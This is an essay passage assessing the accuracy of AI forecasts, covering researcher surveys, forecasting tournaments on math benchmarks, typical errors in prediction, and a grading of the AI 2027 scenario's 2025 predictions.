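Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019 with 296 researchers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Researchers had noticed that AI was learning to write, and their forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, but their date for human-level AI hardly changed, going from 2058 to 2060. The team also contacted people from the 2016 survey again. Among the 49 whose answers they could compare, the date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group the change could be chance.

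The wording of a question can change forecasts more than years of news do. Researchers gave much shorter timelines when Zhang and colleagues asked them for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of arriving than when they asked for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. In the 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. That gap is far larger than how much forecasts changed between most surveys.

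Professional forecasters have also been surprised. In 2021, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems on which models then scored about 7%. They predicted 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts said 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, said 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. The result favours the experts by a factor of

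8.6 / 2.3 ≈ 3.7

but both groups had thought it very unlikely. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Moving every expert date earlier to correct for this could make some forecasts worse. Someone who had learned from the 1960s, when predictions were too early, would have moved the 2016 dates later and made the mathematics forecast even less accurate. Benchmarks are also the part of AI that has improved fastest, so experts who underestimate progress on them may still be right about robots or about how long companies take to reorganise their work.

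### Errors that cut across methods

*Futurism's Track Record* reports that past futurists judged what would be technically possible far better than ordinary informed opinion did, but showed little ability to predict the social consequences. Early AI strategists repeated this pattern. They misjudged governments and voters, and Moravec and Bostrom also misjudged spending because they foresaw faster chips but overlooked investors. Any forecast that assumes society stays the same while the technology improves is likely to miss such reactions.

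Forecasters also tend to assume that the AI methods of their own day will last. Yudkowsky expected rival AIs to stay incompatible because the hand-built systems of 2008 were incompatible. Dreyfus was right about the programs of 1965 but also said that digital computers might be close to their limit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, avoided this mistake in 1961. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and components worked in groups. That is a fair description of a neural network, although ordinary digital chips can run one.

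A forecast that is vague enough can't be proved wrong. Mullins found that 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. In 1964, for example, RAND's experts predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The American army had already introduced the bazooka in 1942, so Mullins's team assumed it had misunderstood the prediction.

I. J. Good made much clearer forecasts than John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take five to 500 years. Good was wrong and McCarthy may well be right, but McCarthy's range was too wide to plan around. If every year in it were equally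 likely, each would have a chance of about 0.2%.

Reporters add errors of their own. A 1970 *Life* article quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other mistakes in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Critics of AI have often cited the quotation as proof of the field's overconfidence.

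### Few predictions and known outcomes

Five expectations are too few to rank methods with much confidence. Someone who guessed at random on five yes-or-no questions would get at least four right 19% of the time, and predictions that share an assumption give even less information than five independent ones. Yudkowsky made most of the predictions from theory and Hanson made many of those from history, so a difference in accuracy between the methods may instead reflect a difference between the two forecasters.

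Fame also biases the sample. People remember Yudkowsky and Kurzweil partly because they made striking claims, and nobody has collected the forecasts of the many researchers who wrote something cautious and were forgotten. Sarma and colleagues add that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to show how reliable anyone's probabilities are.

Anyone scoring the early predictions in 2026 already knows what happened. People who know an outcome tend to believe it was inevitable, and they even misremember their own forecasts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues recommend hiding the author's name from the scorer, or at least having the scorer imagine that the Archbishop of Canterbury wrote the prediction. The 2023 review of Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate used neither method, and its readers disagreed about the result in familiar ways.

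### AI 2027

Some later forecasters have tried to prevent these arguments by writing claims that others can score. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional AI company and includes dates and numbers.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks | Mid-2025 | A few months late: Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66% in November |
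| Agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | Mid-2025 | Missed: the best models scored about 75% in August and 81% in November |
| The leading company has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP | Late 2025 | Probably missed: Epoch AI's largest estimate is about half that |
| AI codes better than the best human engineers | March 2027 | Not yet due |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that speed, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer become

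23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months

which moves it from March 2027 to March 2028. Yudkowsky's critics have argued for years about what he meant in 2008, whereas this grade took ten months and came from the forecasters themselves. They had an interest in a good mark, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

Exact numbers depend on good measurements, and SWE-bench Verified was a poor one. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model could reach 85% only by passing some of the faulty tests.

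A forecast can also be precise because of a weak model. A blogger writing as titotal pointed out in 2025 that one version of the timeline model behind *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together add up to a finite total:

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In the AI 2027 model, AI reached unlimited ability within four years almost regardless of how capable it was at the start. The AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025. AI 2027 also presented 2027 as the most likely year, not a certain one, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028, so a superhuman programmer in 2029 would count against the forecast much less than the title suggests.

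Unlike most early strategists, Kokotajlo and his colleagues also forecast how people would react. Their story includes protests in Washington, a leak to the press and growing White House control over the leading company. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. In the summer of 2026, 6% of actual voters put it among their top two problems.
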